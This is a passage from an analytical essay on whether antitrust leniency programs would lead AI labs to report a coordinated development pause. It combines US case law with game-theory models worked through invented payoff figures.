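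The usual argument for an AI pause has the same structure. Its supporters say that labs racing one another will skimp on safety, so the race has to slow down. This is a claim that competition itself is dangerous, which the Court refused to hear. One of the Chamber's experts thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing any other kind of benefit against harm to competition. The expert also worried that once safety counted, agencies would have to consider every other social goal that became fashionable.

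Labs could try to argue that safety benefits competition. Customers cannot easily tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a shared minimum standard might make them more willing to buy, and the Court said that some professional rules can promote competition. This argument suits a rule against releasing any model that fails a particular test, but it is much less convincing for a rule against training any model until spring.

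An appeals court was more receptive in 1993, in a case about MIT and the Ivy League universities. They had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had opened the universities to poorer students. It reasoned partly that wider access improved what the universities offered, and it also gave weight to their nonprofit status. An AI company with paying subscribers and outside investors would find it harder to argue that it should be treated like a nonprofit.

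*Professional Engineers* was a civil suit, and the only remedy was an injunction against the Society. People who cite it against a pause are probably right that a pause would expose labs to civil liability. But the case does little to show that a pause is a crime, and leniency applies only to crimes.

### How a lab would fare under the leniency conditions

Suppose prosecutors did regard a pause as criminal. A lab that wanted leniency would still have to qualify.

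Type A leniency is available only if the Division has received no information about the offense from any other source. The published condition does not require that source to be confidential, so a press release or newspaper story would seem to count. Labs that had announced a pause would probably be ineligible for Type A from the start. They might also be ineligible for Type B, which is unavailable once the Division has enough evidence to convict the applicant. If the agreement is the crime, and the labs have posted the signed text on their websites, prosecutors already have most of the evidence they need. Publicity could therefore leave every lab ineligible, which would be bad for a lab that later faced charges but would help the pause last, because no lab could gain immunity by reporting first.

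Complete openness would also make charges less likely, because the labs would look less like conspirators. But few agreements are completely open. The labs might publish the length of a pause but not how they monitor one another or what happens to a lab that cheats. A lab could still receive leniency for reporting those private terms if they were criminal.

Prompt reporting is a different problem, because the board would usually know of a pause from the start. A lab could hardly leave billions of dollars' worth of chips underused without telling its board. If two chief executives agreed to a pause by telephone and told nobody, their companies might technically not have discovered it, but the boards would probably learn of it by the next budget meeting. When the board knows from the start, the lab has perhaps a few weeks to report. A lab that waited until the eighth month would have to explain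 what it had discovered since the first.

The lab might point to a new court decision, or to a new general counsel who read the law more strictly, but the Division could reject either excuse. If another company were buying the lab, the buyer might have a better chance. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to presume against charging a buyer that reports the target's offense before the deal closes, but the parties must still meet all the relevant leniency requirements, which presumably include promptness. A pause is therefore most vulnerable to a leniency application just after it begins.

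Anthropic is the lab most at risk from the rule that an applicant must not clearly have been the originator. If the labs reached an agreement that grew out of Amodei's September essay, the others could name Anthropic as the originator and cite the essay as evidence. Anthropic could reply that the Future of Life Institute had proposed a pause in 2023, that employees of several labs had asked for the means to slow down in July, and that all the companies had negotiated the final terms. A shared role would keep it eligible, but the Division would decide whether to believe that account. If it didn't, the lab that had most wanted the pause might be denied leniency, and the more reluctant labs would have one fewer competitor in the race to report first.

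A developer outside the pause does not need leniency, because it has committed no crime. It can complain to the Division, and if the Division learned of the agreement that way, no lab inside it could get Type A leniency. But an excluded rival may not want to complain, because it gains ground if it can keep training while the leaders hold back. It would be more likely to object if the pause came with standards it could not meet, or if customers began to treat membership as a sign of safety. A supplier such as Nvidia has a simpler motive to complain, since a joint cap on computing power would limit its chip sales to the labs.

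### Separate public statements

In the loosest kind of pause, several chief executives announce, one after another, that their companies will slow down. This is close to the public record of September 2026. Without an agreement, such announcements are not a crime, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), courts dismiss civil complaints that allege only parallel conduct.

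Public statements can still lead to civil antitrust action. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, used a conference call with investors to explain how its main rival could help end a price war. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled without a fine. In 2024 the FTC accused the founder of Pioneer, an oil company, of using public statements and private messages to urge rivals to hold back production. The FTC set aside the resulting order in 2025, after Andrew Ferguson had become chairman. A lab that says it will pause if others do therefore faces some civil risk, though perhaps not much under the present commission.

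Felstead finds an older example in OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. A promise to stop competing can be unilateral, but the other project would have to accept the assistance, and the two companies might then have an agreement.

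As long as everything is public, a lab has nothing new to report. The Division can already read the posts, and the lab would have to confess to an agreement that it does not believe it made, so neither type of leniency would help. If the labs had also made a private promise, such as a commitment on pace in the safety talks that OpenAI's Chris Lehane described in September, a lab could report it. The lab would probably have to use Type B, since the *Buist* complaint already alleges an agreement.

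### A secret cap on computing power

Four labs might instead secretly agree to cap the computing power each uses on any training run. This is the closest a pause comes to an ordinary cartel. Labs need computing power to make frontier models, roughly as cement makers need kiln time, so the cap limits what they can make. The labs would also be agreeing, as buyers, to buy less, which could lower chip prices at the suppliers' expense.

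Keeping the cap secret would do the labs the most damage in court. Prosecutors would ask why the labs had hidden it from the public if they had adopted it to protect the public. The labs might answer that they did not want Chinese developers to know how long they had to catch up. That is a real concern, but it would be less convincing from four companies that stood to save money on chips than from a government.

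The first premise is strongest for such a cap. Prosecutors could charge it without stretching the law very far, and the Division would not already know about it, so the first lab to come forward could qualify for Type A leniency if it met the other conditions. That lab would also have good evidence, because the labs would need some way to check one another's chips.

### A public pause with private terms on release dates

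A mixed arrangement is harder to judge. Suppose the labs announce that they will not train larger models for six months, and outside evaluators confirm that they have stopped. In private, the labs also agree on when each will release the models it has already finished, say OpenAI in March and Google in May, so that no lab uses the pause to take customers from the others.

The public half has a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason, but the private half has a much lower chance because spacing out launches protects revenue and has no obvious safety benefit. It resembles the market allocation on the Justice Department's list, except that the labs divide up months instead of territories. The labs could have a stronger case if the dates came from a shared testing schedule, since evaluators may be unable to examine every model at once, but then they would have had little reason to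 keep the dates private.

The type of leniency the reporting lab can get depends on whether the Division sees one conspiracy or two. If the release dates are a separate offense, the Division has heard nothing about it, and the first lab to report can get Type A. If they are further terms of a publicly known pause, the Division may decide it already had information about the offense. The lab could then get only Type B, which gives executives weaker protection.

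A lab's lawyers would prefer to treat the pause and the agreement on release dates as two separate conspiracies. But a leniency letter that covered only the release dates would not protect the lab if prosecutors later charged the pause. The lawyers would want to settle what the letter covers before anyone confessed.

### A pause convened by the government

Labs that pause because a law or regulation requires it do not violate antitrust law, as Felstead points out. A request from the White House does not give them the same protection. In *Socony-Vacuum*, federal officials had encouraged at least part of the oil companies' gasoline program, and the companies raised this in their defense. The Supreme Court answered that officials who knew of the program and "winked at" it could not grant immunity, because Congress had not given them that power.

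The White House accord of September 29 does not limit development, so it is not a pause. But if the companies used its regular meetings to agree on a pace of development, President Trump's involvement would not make that agreement legal. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the accord as self-policing and argued that self-regulation by large technology companies had failed (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). A court might also see the accord as self-policing, but on the grounds that it was a voluntary arrangement among competitors that the government had only encouraged.

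Criminal charges would still be very unlikely, at least from the administration that called the meeting. Courts have sometimes accepted the defense that a responsible official assured the defendants their conduct was legal, and a jury would probably sympathize with companies that did what the president asked.

A lab would also have little to report. Type A leniency could in principle still be available, because it depends on what the Antitrust Division has heard, and the White House may know things the Division does not. But a lab would be unlikely to confess to the Division about a plan that other officials had proposed. The exception is again any private bargain that went beyond what the officials had requested.

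### How seriously to take the threat of prosecution in 2026

Officials' public comments in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about the antitrust exemption and were hostile to it. Godoy described Ferguson's remarks on September 15 as the first public indication of how the Trump administration viewed the idea. Ferguson objected that the regulation the companies wanted along with an exemption would protect them from new competitors. But he also said President Trump would set AI policy, and in any case the FTC cannot bring criminal charges.

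In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Commentators outside government were also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but also set out how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

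Refusing an exemption leaves the ordinary law in place, which is not the same as threatening to prosecute. A top US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more before deciding whether safety collaborations were a problem at all, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Omeed Assefi had made similar remarks in April, while acting head of the Antitrust Division. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Assefi said that the Division talked about information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", and wanted to crack down on unlawful collaborations. But Assefi was open to "creative solutions" and declined to comment on reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. These remarks suggest that officials were paying attention, but give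 little sign that they were considering an indictment.

Leadership turnover and political intervention at the Division make its behavior harder to predict. Semafor reported that Gail Slater, Assefi's predecessor, was forced out after lobbyists bypassed the antitrust team in a monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who took direct control of the Division in mid-2026, has defended political appointees' role in enforcement. In Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*, he said that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials.

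The career staff have also changed. According to Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*, the Division's chief said, months before leaving, that applicants no longer needed the substantial profile the Division once required.

Hesitant prosecutors under political direction seem unlikely to choose an AI pause as a test case, particularly a pause the president liked. But they could also be directed to pursue a lab that had fallen out with the administration. Such a lab would have more reason than most to want a written promise of immunity. It would be relying on the same officials to keep that promise, though the courts would offer some protection once it had signed a leniency agreement.

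Prosecutors generally have five years from the end of a conspiracy to bring Sherman Act charges. If a pause ended in 2027, they could still charge the labs in 2032, under a different president and probably a different head of the Antitrust Division. A lab that felt safe from prosecution in 2026 would have to guess what those officials would think of its agreement.

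## When reporting pays: a worked model

Even if prosecutors treated a pause as a crime, a lab would report it only if it gained by doing so. The argument's second premise is that the first lab to report does gain, and its third is that each lab fears another will report first. Economists have studied both premises for ordinary cartels since about 2000, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models fit a pause reasonably well, except that the economists assume companies care only about money.

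### Why cartel members ever keep their word

Two cement makers that agree to cut production for a single year will both cheat. If they face each other every year, cheating loses them later profits, because the other cement maker notices the extra supply and both return to competing. A cement maker that cares enough about later years will give up this year's extra profit to keep the agreement going. Economists call this a repeated game, and they usually assume that one act of cheating ends cooperation forever. Real cartels sometimes recover from a quarrel, but the assumption gives the agreement its best chance of holding.

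This works only if the future is open-ended. If every lab knows that an agreement ends in December, none has anything to lose by cheating in December. The labs can all foresee that, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Taken literally, this would rule out a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023, with or without antitrust law. That is probably too pessimistic, because labs that had finished one pause might still need each other's cooperation later, but an open-ended pause is easier to sustain.

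*The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) adds antitrust enforcement to this game. In its model, two firms have to talk to collude, and talking leaves evidence. Each year the authority may find the evidence, and either firm may hand it over. A firm that reports also breaks the agreement, since its rival will compete from then on anyway. So a firm can stay, leave quietly, or leave and report, and a lab in a pause would have the same choices.

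### A lab's choice in an ordinary year

The figures in this example are invented. A lab earns 10 a year while all the labs pause. If it alone resumes, it earns 16 that year and 6 a year afterwards, when all the labs race. Each year's earnings count 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting now, is worth 10. In every year that the lab takes part in the pause, including the year it leaves, it runs a 5% risk of a penalty of 64, which costs it 3.2 a year on average. As in the model of Aubert and colleagues, the labs pay any penalty and then continue the pause.

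- If the lab stays, it gets 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 a year forever, which is worth 68.
- If it leaves quietly, it gets 16 − 3.2 = 12.8 this year and 6 a year afterwards. The later years are worth 54 today, so the total is 66.8.
- If it leaves and reports, and leniency cancels the whole penalty, it gets 16 this year and the same 54 afterwards, a total of 70.

Without leniency the lab stays, because staying is worth 1.2 more than leaving quietly. With leniency it leaves and reports. The second premise therefore holds in this example, and leniency is what tips the choice. (The figures ignore the chance that the other labs report the one that left, which would make leaving quietly much worse.)

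But the risk of a penalty weakens this pause nine times as much as leniency does. With no such risk, staying would be worth 100 and leaving 70, a difference of 30. The 5% risk cuts that difference by 28.8, to 1.2, because a lab that stays runs the risk every year, while a lab that leaves runs it only once. Leniency then adds 3.2 to the value of leaving. Congress would therefore help this pause far more by exempting it from antitrust law than by abolishing leniency.

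Aubert and colleagues derived the general condition. Let M be a year's earnings in the pause, D the earnings in the year of leaving, C the earnings in the race, d the weight on next year, and E the average yearly penalty. Full leniency breaks a pause that would otherwise hold only if

D − M ≤ d/(1 − d) × (M − E − C) < D − M + E

The left term is what a lab gains at once by leaving the pause quietly, which is 6 in the example. The middle term, 7.2, is the value of the later years of pausing that the lab gives up by leaving. The right term, 9.2, is the immediate gain plus the penalty the lab avoids by reporting. The left and right terms differ only by E, so leniency can break only a pause that was already close to failing.

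With the other figures unchanged, leniency decides the outcome only if the yearly risk of a penalty is between about 4.7% and 5.2%. At 4% the lab stays even if it can report, and at 6% it leaves even if it can't. The example uses 5% because it falls within this narrow range.

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic, and changing them widens the range. An authority that had just punished a pause would probably not let it continue. If a penalty ends the pause for good, staying is worth 65.5. A lab that leaves quietly can also still be charged for about five years. If the 5% risk lasts that long, leaving quietly is worth about 58, while leaving and reporting is still worth 70. With both changes, leniency determines whether a lab stays or leaves at any yearly risk between about 4.1% and 6.25%. Above that, a lab would do better never to join.

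Reporting also has to leave the lab owing little. On the original figures, the lab gains only 2 by reporting instead of staying. If it escaped 95% of the penalty, it would still owe 3.2, so it would prefer to stay. Compensation for the victims could easily come to 3.2.

The example's penalty of 64 is severe, at more than six years of the lab's earnings in the pause. If it were 10, staying would be worth 95, and leniency would matter only if the yearly risk exceeded 30%.

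Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, listed three ways ordinary leniency can destabilize a cartel: it gives a member that defects and reports protection from fines, it protects that member from its partners' punishment, and it makes membership riskier. The lab in the example responds only to the protection from fines. The added risk of membership comes from what the other members might do, and it matters most when they have reason to hurry.

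### The race once an inquiry opens

Harrington (2008) pointed out in *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* that if the risk of a penalty is the same every year, a cartel that forms should never report itself. A firm that has no reason to report in the first year has no new reason in the fifth. Since real cartels do report years after forming, something must change in between, so Harrington let the risk of conviction vary from year to year.

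An official inquiry is the obvious change that could make reporting pay. In *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, Motta and Polo (2003) found that leniency had no effect in their model if firms could claim it only before an inquiry opened. Once one is under way, a firm is much more likely to face the full penalty, so it has more reason to give evidence in return for a lower one. The reduction has to be large, because a firm that confesses also gives up the future profits it would have kept if the inquiry had failed.

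Suppose, again with invented figures, that prosecutors open an inquiry into a pause between two labs. If both stay silent, each has a 25% chance of being convicted and paying a penalty of 64, for an average cost of 16. Reporting costs a lab 20 in compensation, legal work and lost goodwill, whether or not it reports first. The first to report escapes the penalty, and the other pays it. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each pays 20 plus half of 64, or 52 on average.

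| Average cost to a lab | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab stays silent | 16 | 64 |
| The lab reports | 20 | 52 |

A lab that is sure whether its rival will report should do the same as the rival, but usually it will not be sure. If it puts the chance that the rival reports at 25%, staying silent means a 75% chance of losing 16 and a 25% chance of losing 64, an average loss of 28. Reporting also has an average loss of 28. Silence is best only while the chance that the rival reports is below 25%. In Harrington's models, a firm that applies too late bears only the ordinary penalty, with no added loss from reporting. On that assumption, a lab should report once the chance exceeds about 15%.

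If suspicion leads both labs to report, each loses 52 when it could have lost 16.

The amount of suspicion a lab can tolerate depends heavily on the strength of the inquiry:

| Chance of conviction if both stay silent | Silence is best while the chance that the rival reports is below |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 6% |
| Above 31.25% | Silence is never best |

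At 31.25%, a lab loses 20 by staying silent, the same as by reporting, even if its rival is certain to stay silent. Above that point, a lab should report whatever its rival does, and the two labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Below it, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does. Harrington showed that an authority can turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma by making leniency more generous, and called the result the "race to the courthouse" effect.

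### Fear of prosecutors and fear of the other lab

In *Corporate Leniency Programs when Firms Have Private Information* (2013), Harrington separated two motives for reporting. Under the prosecution effect, a firm reports because it thinks the authority may convict it anyway. Under the pre-emption effect, it reports because it thinks another member is about to. In the example with a 25% risk of conviction, the prosecution effect alone is not enough to make a lab report, since its expected loss is 16 if it stays silent and 20 if it reports. A lab that still reports does so because it thinks the other lab is about to.

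Harrington introduced pre-emption partly to explain why the first applicant typically comes forward alone, when its partners don't seem to have expected it. In earlier models, either every member reports or none does, because they all have the same information. A lone applicant makes sense if each member has its own information about how strong the authority's case is. One member may have heard a big customer complain. Another may already be under investigation in a different market, as Archer Daniels Midland was over citric acid when it also belonged to a cartel in sodium gluconate.

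The labs would also have private information of this kind. Each would know what its own executives had written about the pause and which of its employees had left angry. Suppose Google learned from a contact in Washington that prosecutors had lost interest. It would still have to wonder whether OpenAI knew. If Google thought OpenAI was worried enough to report, the news would be no reason for Google to keep quiet.

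Harrington proved that if leniency is generous enough, firms with private information always report, even those that have seen almost nothing to worry them. Suppose that only a firm with extremely reassuring information would stay silent. Such a firm knows that its rival's information is probably less reassuring, so it expects the rival to report and tries to report first.

Private information has the opposite effect when leniency is limited. Firms that initially doubt the authority's case may then need two worrying signs before they report, but a firm that can't see its rival's information has only its own. In one of Harrington's examples, private information made conviction more likely if a reporting firm paid less than about 71.5% of the full penalty, and less likely if it paid more. The lab that pays 20 to avoid 64 is well below that threshold, but a lab that owed large damages after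 reporting might not be.

A stronger case makes each firm more afraid of conviction. Each also knows that the other is more afraid, which gives it a further reason to report, and so on. In one of Harrington's calculations, reporting firms paid half the penalty. When firms' initial belief that the authority had a strong case rose from 20% to 30%, the chance of conviction rose by 13.5 percentage points. An authority can exploit this by bluffing. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) models an authority that alone knows how strong its case is. The authority may open an inquiry with a weak case because the firms might confess anyway.

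Still, Harrington thought pre-emption would work only if firms had some fear of prosecution. With no chance of conviction, firms that could settle on the outcome best for all of them would stay silent, though people in experiments don't always settle on that outcome. In the example, a lab facing no risk of conviction should report only if it thought its rival was more than 62.5% likely to report, and it is hard to see why it would think that if the rival faced no risk either.

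The third premise is therefore plausible once a serious criminal inquiry is under way, but weak before then. With a 5% risk of conviction, reporting would pay only if a lab thought its rival more likely than not to report, and even a lab that intensely dislikes its rival may not expect it to confess to a felony.

The model of the two labs' race to report also leaves out the value of the pause itself. Harrington's 2013 model omits this kind of value too, because it covers firms whose cartel has already collapsed and that only want to pay as little as possible. Labs under investigation might still want to keep pausing. On the figures for an ordinary year, a continuing pause is worth 68 to a lab and an AI race is worth 60, so a report that immediately restarted the AI race would lower each lab's payoff by another 8. Including this loss, a lab does best to stay silent as long as the chance that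 its rival reports is below 50%.

### When leniency makes a pause cheaper

Leniency can also strengthen a cartel, since each member may be the one that escapes punishment. Motta and Polo showed that some cartels would form only because leniency exists. The firms agree in advance that whenever the authority investigates them, they will confess, pay reduced fines, and resume colluding after the case ends. Motta and Polo assumed that every firm that confesses gets the discount, which American policy doesn't allow, but leniency can have a similar effect when only one firm gets it.

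Leniency broke the pause when the penalty came without warning, but it makes the pause more attractive when the labs can see an inquiry coming. Suppose the 5% yearly risk of a penalty becomes a 5% yearly chance of an inquiry that is certain to succeed, and both labs know about it in advance. They race to report, and each has an even chance of winning and escaping the penalty of 64. A lab's average yearly penalty falls from 3.2 to 1.6, which raises the value of staying from 68 to 84, or to about 77 if the reports end the pause for good. Both figures are higher than the 70 that a lab gets by leaving and reporting before any inquiry.

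Harrington's 2008 model includes both effects. When leniency is generous, it generally encourages firms to break ranks more than it reassures loyal members. A firm that defects alone gets the whole discount immediately, while a loyal member gets it only if there is an inquiry and that member reports first. Harrington concluded that waiving all penalties for the first firm to report was the best policy against cartels, or close to it, under plausible conditions. The labs with a warning fare differently because they face either no inquiry or one they are sure to lose. Harrington's firms also face inquiries with uncertain outcomes, which is when leaving and reporting is most tempting.

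Leniency applications can also take up prosecutors' time. Harrington and Chang (2012), in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, modeled an authority whose limited staff must handle both leniency applications and its own investigations. They quoted a 2007 account of a European Commission cartel office with about 60 staff and 50 cartel cases. If applications crowd out other cases, a cartel whose members all keep quiet is less likely to be caught. Harrington and Chang found that unstable cartels mostly fear a race for leniency, while stable ones mostly fear detection by other means, so a leniency program can shorten the lives of unstable cartels and lengthen those of stable ones.

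A small drop in the yearly risk can change the lab's choice in an ordinary year. If the leniency program kept prosecutors so busy that the risk fell from 5% to 4%, staying would be worth 74.4, and the lab would not report.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table returns to the lab's choice in an ordinary year and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Stay | Leave quietly | Leave and report | What the lab does |
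| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 | 66.8 | 70 | Reports |
| Reporting earns no discount | 68 | 66.8 | 6 | Stays |
| The lab values the pause at an extra 1 a year | 78 | 66.8 | 70 | Stays |
| Next year counts 0.95 | 136 | 126.8 | 130 | Stays |
| A year alone in front is worth 60 | 68 | 110.8 | 114 | Leaves, with or without leniency |

If reporting earns no discount, the second premise fails. A lab that reports gives prosecutors the evidence to convict it and pays the full 64. It would not race to report during an inquiry either, because the most it can lose by staying silent is the same 64. The third premise is then weak too, since no lab has reason to expect another to report. Reporting might earn no discount for labs that had published all the terms of their pause.

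Labs might also cooperate only on testing, in a way that is probably lawful but looks like collusion. Aubert and colleagues worried that a firm in such an arrangement might falsely denounce it to collect a reward. If reporting earns only immunity, the temptation is small. Suppose that joint testing raises a racing lab's earnings from 6 to 7 a year, and that prosecutors have a 5% chance of investigating it and, if they do, a 20% chance of mistaking it for a cartel. Reporting would spare the lab an average penalty of 0.64 this year but forfeit later benefits worth about 3.2, so the lab would do better to continue the joint testing.

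A lab that values safety for its own sake has another reason to stay. On these figures, staying is as good as reporting if the lab values the added safety at 0.2 a year, or 2% of its earnings. If a penalty would end the pause, that threshold rises to about 0.65. The second premise is therefore false for a lab that thinks the pause is even modestly useful, provided staying and reporting are as close financially as they are here.

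Concern for safety is less reliable protection during an inquiry. Suppose each lab would lose 32 if the pause ended, counting both lost earnings and added danger. A lab then does best to stay silent as long as the chance that its rival reports is below 75%. Above that, even a lab that badly wants the pause should report, because its silence would probably not save the pause and might expose it to the penalty. A lab may also believe that the world is safer with itself in the lead, in which case concern for safety is a reason to leave the pause.

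Patience has a similar effect to concern for safety, since a patient lab puts more weight on the later years of the pause. If next year counts 0.95 as much as this year, instead of 0.9, the lab stays. Leniency changes the choice only if next year counts between about 0.88 and 0.92, and a less patient lab leaves even without leniency. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, also found that leniency does nothing against sufficiently patient firms, and may even increase collusion. In his model, firms choose how much to collude, and colluding more makes them more likely to be investigated and caught. Labs could similarly agree to slow down a little instead of stopping. But a company that expects the next two years to decide the industry's future is not patient in this sense, because it puts little weight on the years after that.

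Adding more labs makes both premises easier to satisfy. A pause lasts only if every member prefers it, so it depends on the lab that cares least about safety or has the most to gain from racing. During an inquiry, each lab also has more rivals that might report. With four labs and the same figures as in the two-lab race, silence stops being best once each of the other three has about a 10% chance of reporting, which means about a 27% chance that at least one does. Silence becomes best again if all three are nearly certain to report, because the lab would be giving up 20 for little more than a one-in-four chance of being first. Harrington likewise found that the race to the courthouse becomes stronger as the number of firms grows.

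A lead in AI may be worth far more than any fine. If a year as the sole leader is worth 60, leaving is worth 114 and staying is worth 100, even with no antitrust penalties. The lab still does slightly better by reporting when it leaves, so the second premise is true. But the pause would have failed anyway, and leniency affects only whether the departing lab reports to the Justice Department. Many people at the labs seem to think the stakes are at least this high, and if they are right, ordinary defection is a much greater danger to a pause than leniency.

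Aubert and colleagues considered something similar, a cartel in which one firm may make an innovation large enough to take the whole market. After that there is no collusion left to protect, and both firms report to escape the penalty for what they have done. Expecting this, they may keep incriminating records that they would otherwise destroy. With full leniency and a 5% yearly chance of an investigation, a firm whose rival keeps its records should do the same if the yearly chance of such a breakthrough is at least about 4.8%. An AI lab might well estimate a higher chance. The labs would then report only after the pause had collapsed. Late reporting is also common in ordinary cartels. Zhou and Gartner found in *Delays in Leniency Application* that members of European cartels often applied for leniency long after the cartel had ended.

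## How the threat to report can hold an agreement together

Leniency can also give a lab a reason to stay in a pause. A cement maker can't sue a fellow cartel member for producing too much, because courts don't enforce illegal agreements. It can raise its own output in revenge, but that hurts both of them. With leniency, it can instead report the cartel, get immunity for itself and leave the cheat to pay the penalties. A member that expects to be reported if it cheats may keep its promise.

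### Evidence as a hostage

The simplest version of this idea concerns bribery. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, imagine an entrepreneur who bribes an official for an illegal favor. The entrepreneur pays first, so the official can keep the money and do nothing. Suppose the fine for bribery is 100 and there is a 10% chance that an audit will uncover the bribe. Confessing would cost the cheated entrepreneur 100, while staying silent would cost 10 on average. The official can therefore cheat safely, and the entrepreneur, expecting this, never pays.

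Now suppose that anyone who confesses is fined only 5. If the official takes the bribe and doesn't deliver the favor, the entrepreneur does better to confess, so the official delivers it. The two would even deliberately create evidence of the bribe, despite the risk that an auditor finds it, because the threat to confess depends on it. Buccirossi and Spagnolo call this evidence a hostage. The threat works if the reduced fine is no more than the expected fine, which is 10 here. The entrepreneur must also have no reason to confess after receiving the favor, so a large enough reward for informers would make the deal fail.

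Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* describes a similar effect among companies that rig bids for public contracts. If one company underbids the others, they can report the ring, and procurement rules then require the government to rerun the auction, so the cheat loses the contract. The threat tends not to work in ordinary markets with many small buyers, where a company can cheat a little and leave its partners enough profit to prefer keeping quiet.

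A lab that exceeded a cap on computing power by 5% might get away with it for the same reason. Secretly training a much stronger model is a large enough violation to provoke a report, but the report would not undo it. A government can rerun an auction, but a lab that had been reported would still know how to build the model.

### When a lab would believe the threat

The earlier invented figures can illustrate when such a threat would work between two labs. Staying in the pause is again worth 68, and the years of racing after it ends are worth 54, but suppose a year alone in the lead is now worth 30 instead of 16. For about five years, a lab that leaves quietly runs a 5% yearly risk of a penalty of 64, which lowers the value of leaving by 12 on average. Leaving is therefore worth 30 + 54 − 12 = 72, more than the 68 from staying, so without leniency the lab leaves.

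Suppose there is now a leniency program, and reporting costs a lab 20 in compensation, legal work and lost goodwill. Suppose also that Google catches OpenAI training in secret and gives up on the pause. Google's expected penalty is 12 if neither lab reports, but reporting would cost it 20, so its threat to report is not credible.

If reporting cost Google only 5, it would carry out the threat, and OpenAI would end up with 30 + 54 − 64 = 20. But OpenAI could report first. Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, note that a cheater chooses when to cheat, so it is likely to report before its partner does. If reporting also cost OpenAI 5, it could leave and report at once for a total of 79. Google's threat would then be believable but would not keep OpenAI in the pause.

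The threat works only if reporting reduces the payoff to Google, the loyal lab, by less than 12 and the payoff to OpenAI, the cheat, by more than 16.

Labs could differ in what they would gain or lose by reporting. A lab with fewer paying customers may owe less compensation. A lab that clearly originated the pause can't get leniency, so the others could threaten to report it without worrying that it would report first. Anthropic might be in that position if a pause grew out of Amodei's essay, although it is probably the lab that least needs a threat to stay in a pause.

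Google might also prefer to save the pause. If it could persuade OpenAI to stop training and return to the pause, forgiving OpenAI would be worth 68 to Google, while racing would be worth at most 60, even if reporting costs nothing. A lab that strongly values the pause therefore can't easily make a credible threat to report, since reporting would probably end the pause.

The American leniency conditions weaken the threat further. They require an applicant to report promptly, and a lab that holds a report in reserve for months has probably failed to do so. They also disqualify an applicant for coercion. If the lab warned OpenAI in a message to keep pausing or face prosecution, that would look much like coercion, and OpenAI could show the message to the Justice Department.

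If the labs had announced their pause, leniency might not be available to any of them, in which case threatening to apply for it would be pointless. If OpenAI broke the pause, Google could still expose it publicly and resume training. Google would not have to confess to anything, and its accusation would be more convincing if outside evaluators had confirmed the violation.

### Fear of a report after cheating

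OpenAI might also stay in the agreement because it expects Google to report out of fear that OpenAI will. If Google stays silent, it loses 12 when OpenAI is also silent and 64 when OpenAI reports. If Google reports, it loses 20 when OpenAI is silent and 52 on average when both report. The average is 52 because, as in the earlier race, each lab loses 20 whether or not it is first and has an even chance of also receiving the penalty of 64. Google therefore does better by staying silent if it thinks the chance that OpenAI will report is below 40%. A lab that has just caught its partner cheating may well think the chance is higher. The next table gives OpenAI's payoffs, depending on what it expects Google to do after catching it.

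| | Stay | Leave quietly | Leave and report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No leniency | 68 | 72 | Never worthwhile |
| Leniency, and Google would stay silent | 68 | 72 | 64 |
| Leniency, and Google would report | 68 | 20 | 64 |
| Leniency, Google would report, and reporting costs only 5 | 68 | 20 | 79 |

In the third row, leniency keeps the pause in place. OpenAI would leave without leniency, but with it OpenAI would have to report first to protect itself, and the burden of reporting is too great. In the last row, that burden is small, and leniency gives OpenAI a safe way to leave.

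Chen and Harrington (2005), in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation*, found a similar pattern in simulations of price-fixing, where the first company to report paid only a fraction of the full penalty. In their model, a firm that cheats by cutting its price may prefer that nobody report. But the price cut can start a price war, which makes customers suspicious and gives every member a reason to apply for leniency. The cheating firm expects this, so it applies immediately, and may pay more than the average penalty it would have faced without the program.

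In Chen and Harrington's model, leniency helped hold a cartel together only under narrow conditions. With their main assumptions, it either hurt a three-company cartel or made little difference. When they made detection much less sensitive to price changes, the cartel was worth more with leniency than without if the first company to report still paid 22% or 24% of the penalty. At 18%, leniency reduced the cartel's value, and at 16% or less no cartel formed. Waiving the whole penalty always made collusion harder. Chen and Harrington considered the American program partial because a company with immunity still owes damages. A lab's liability to its customers could similarly put a pause in the range where leniency helps hold it together.

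### Reporting to hurt a rival

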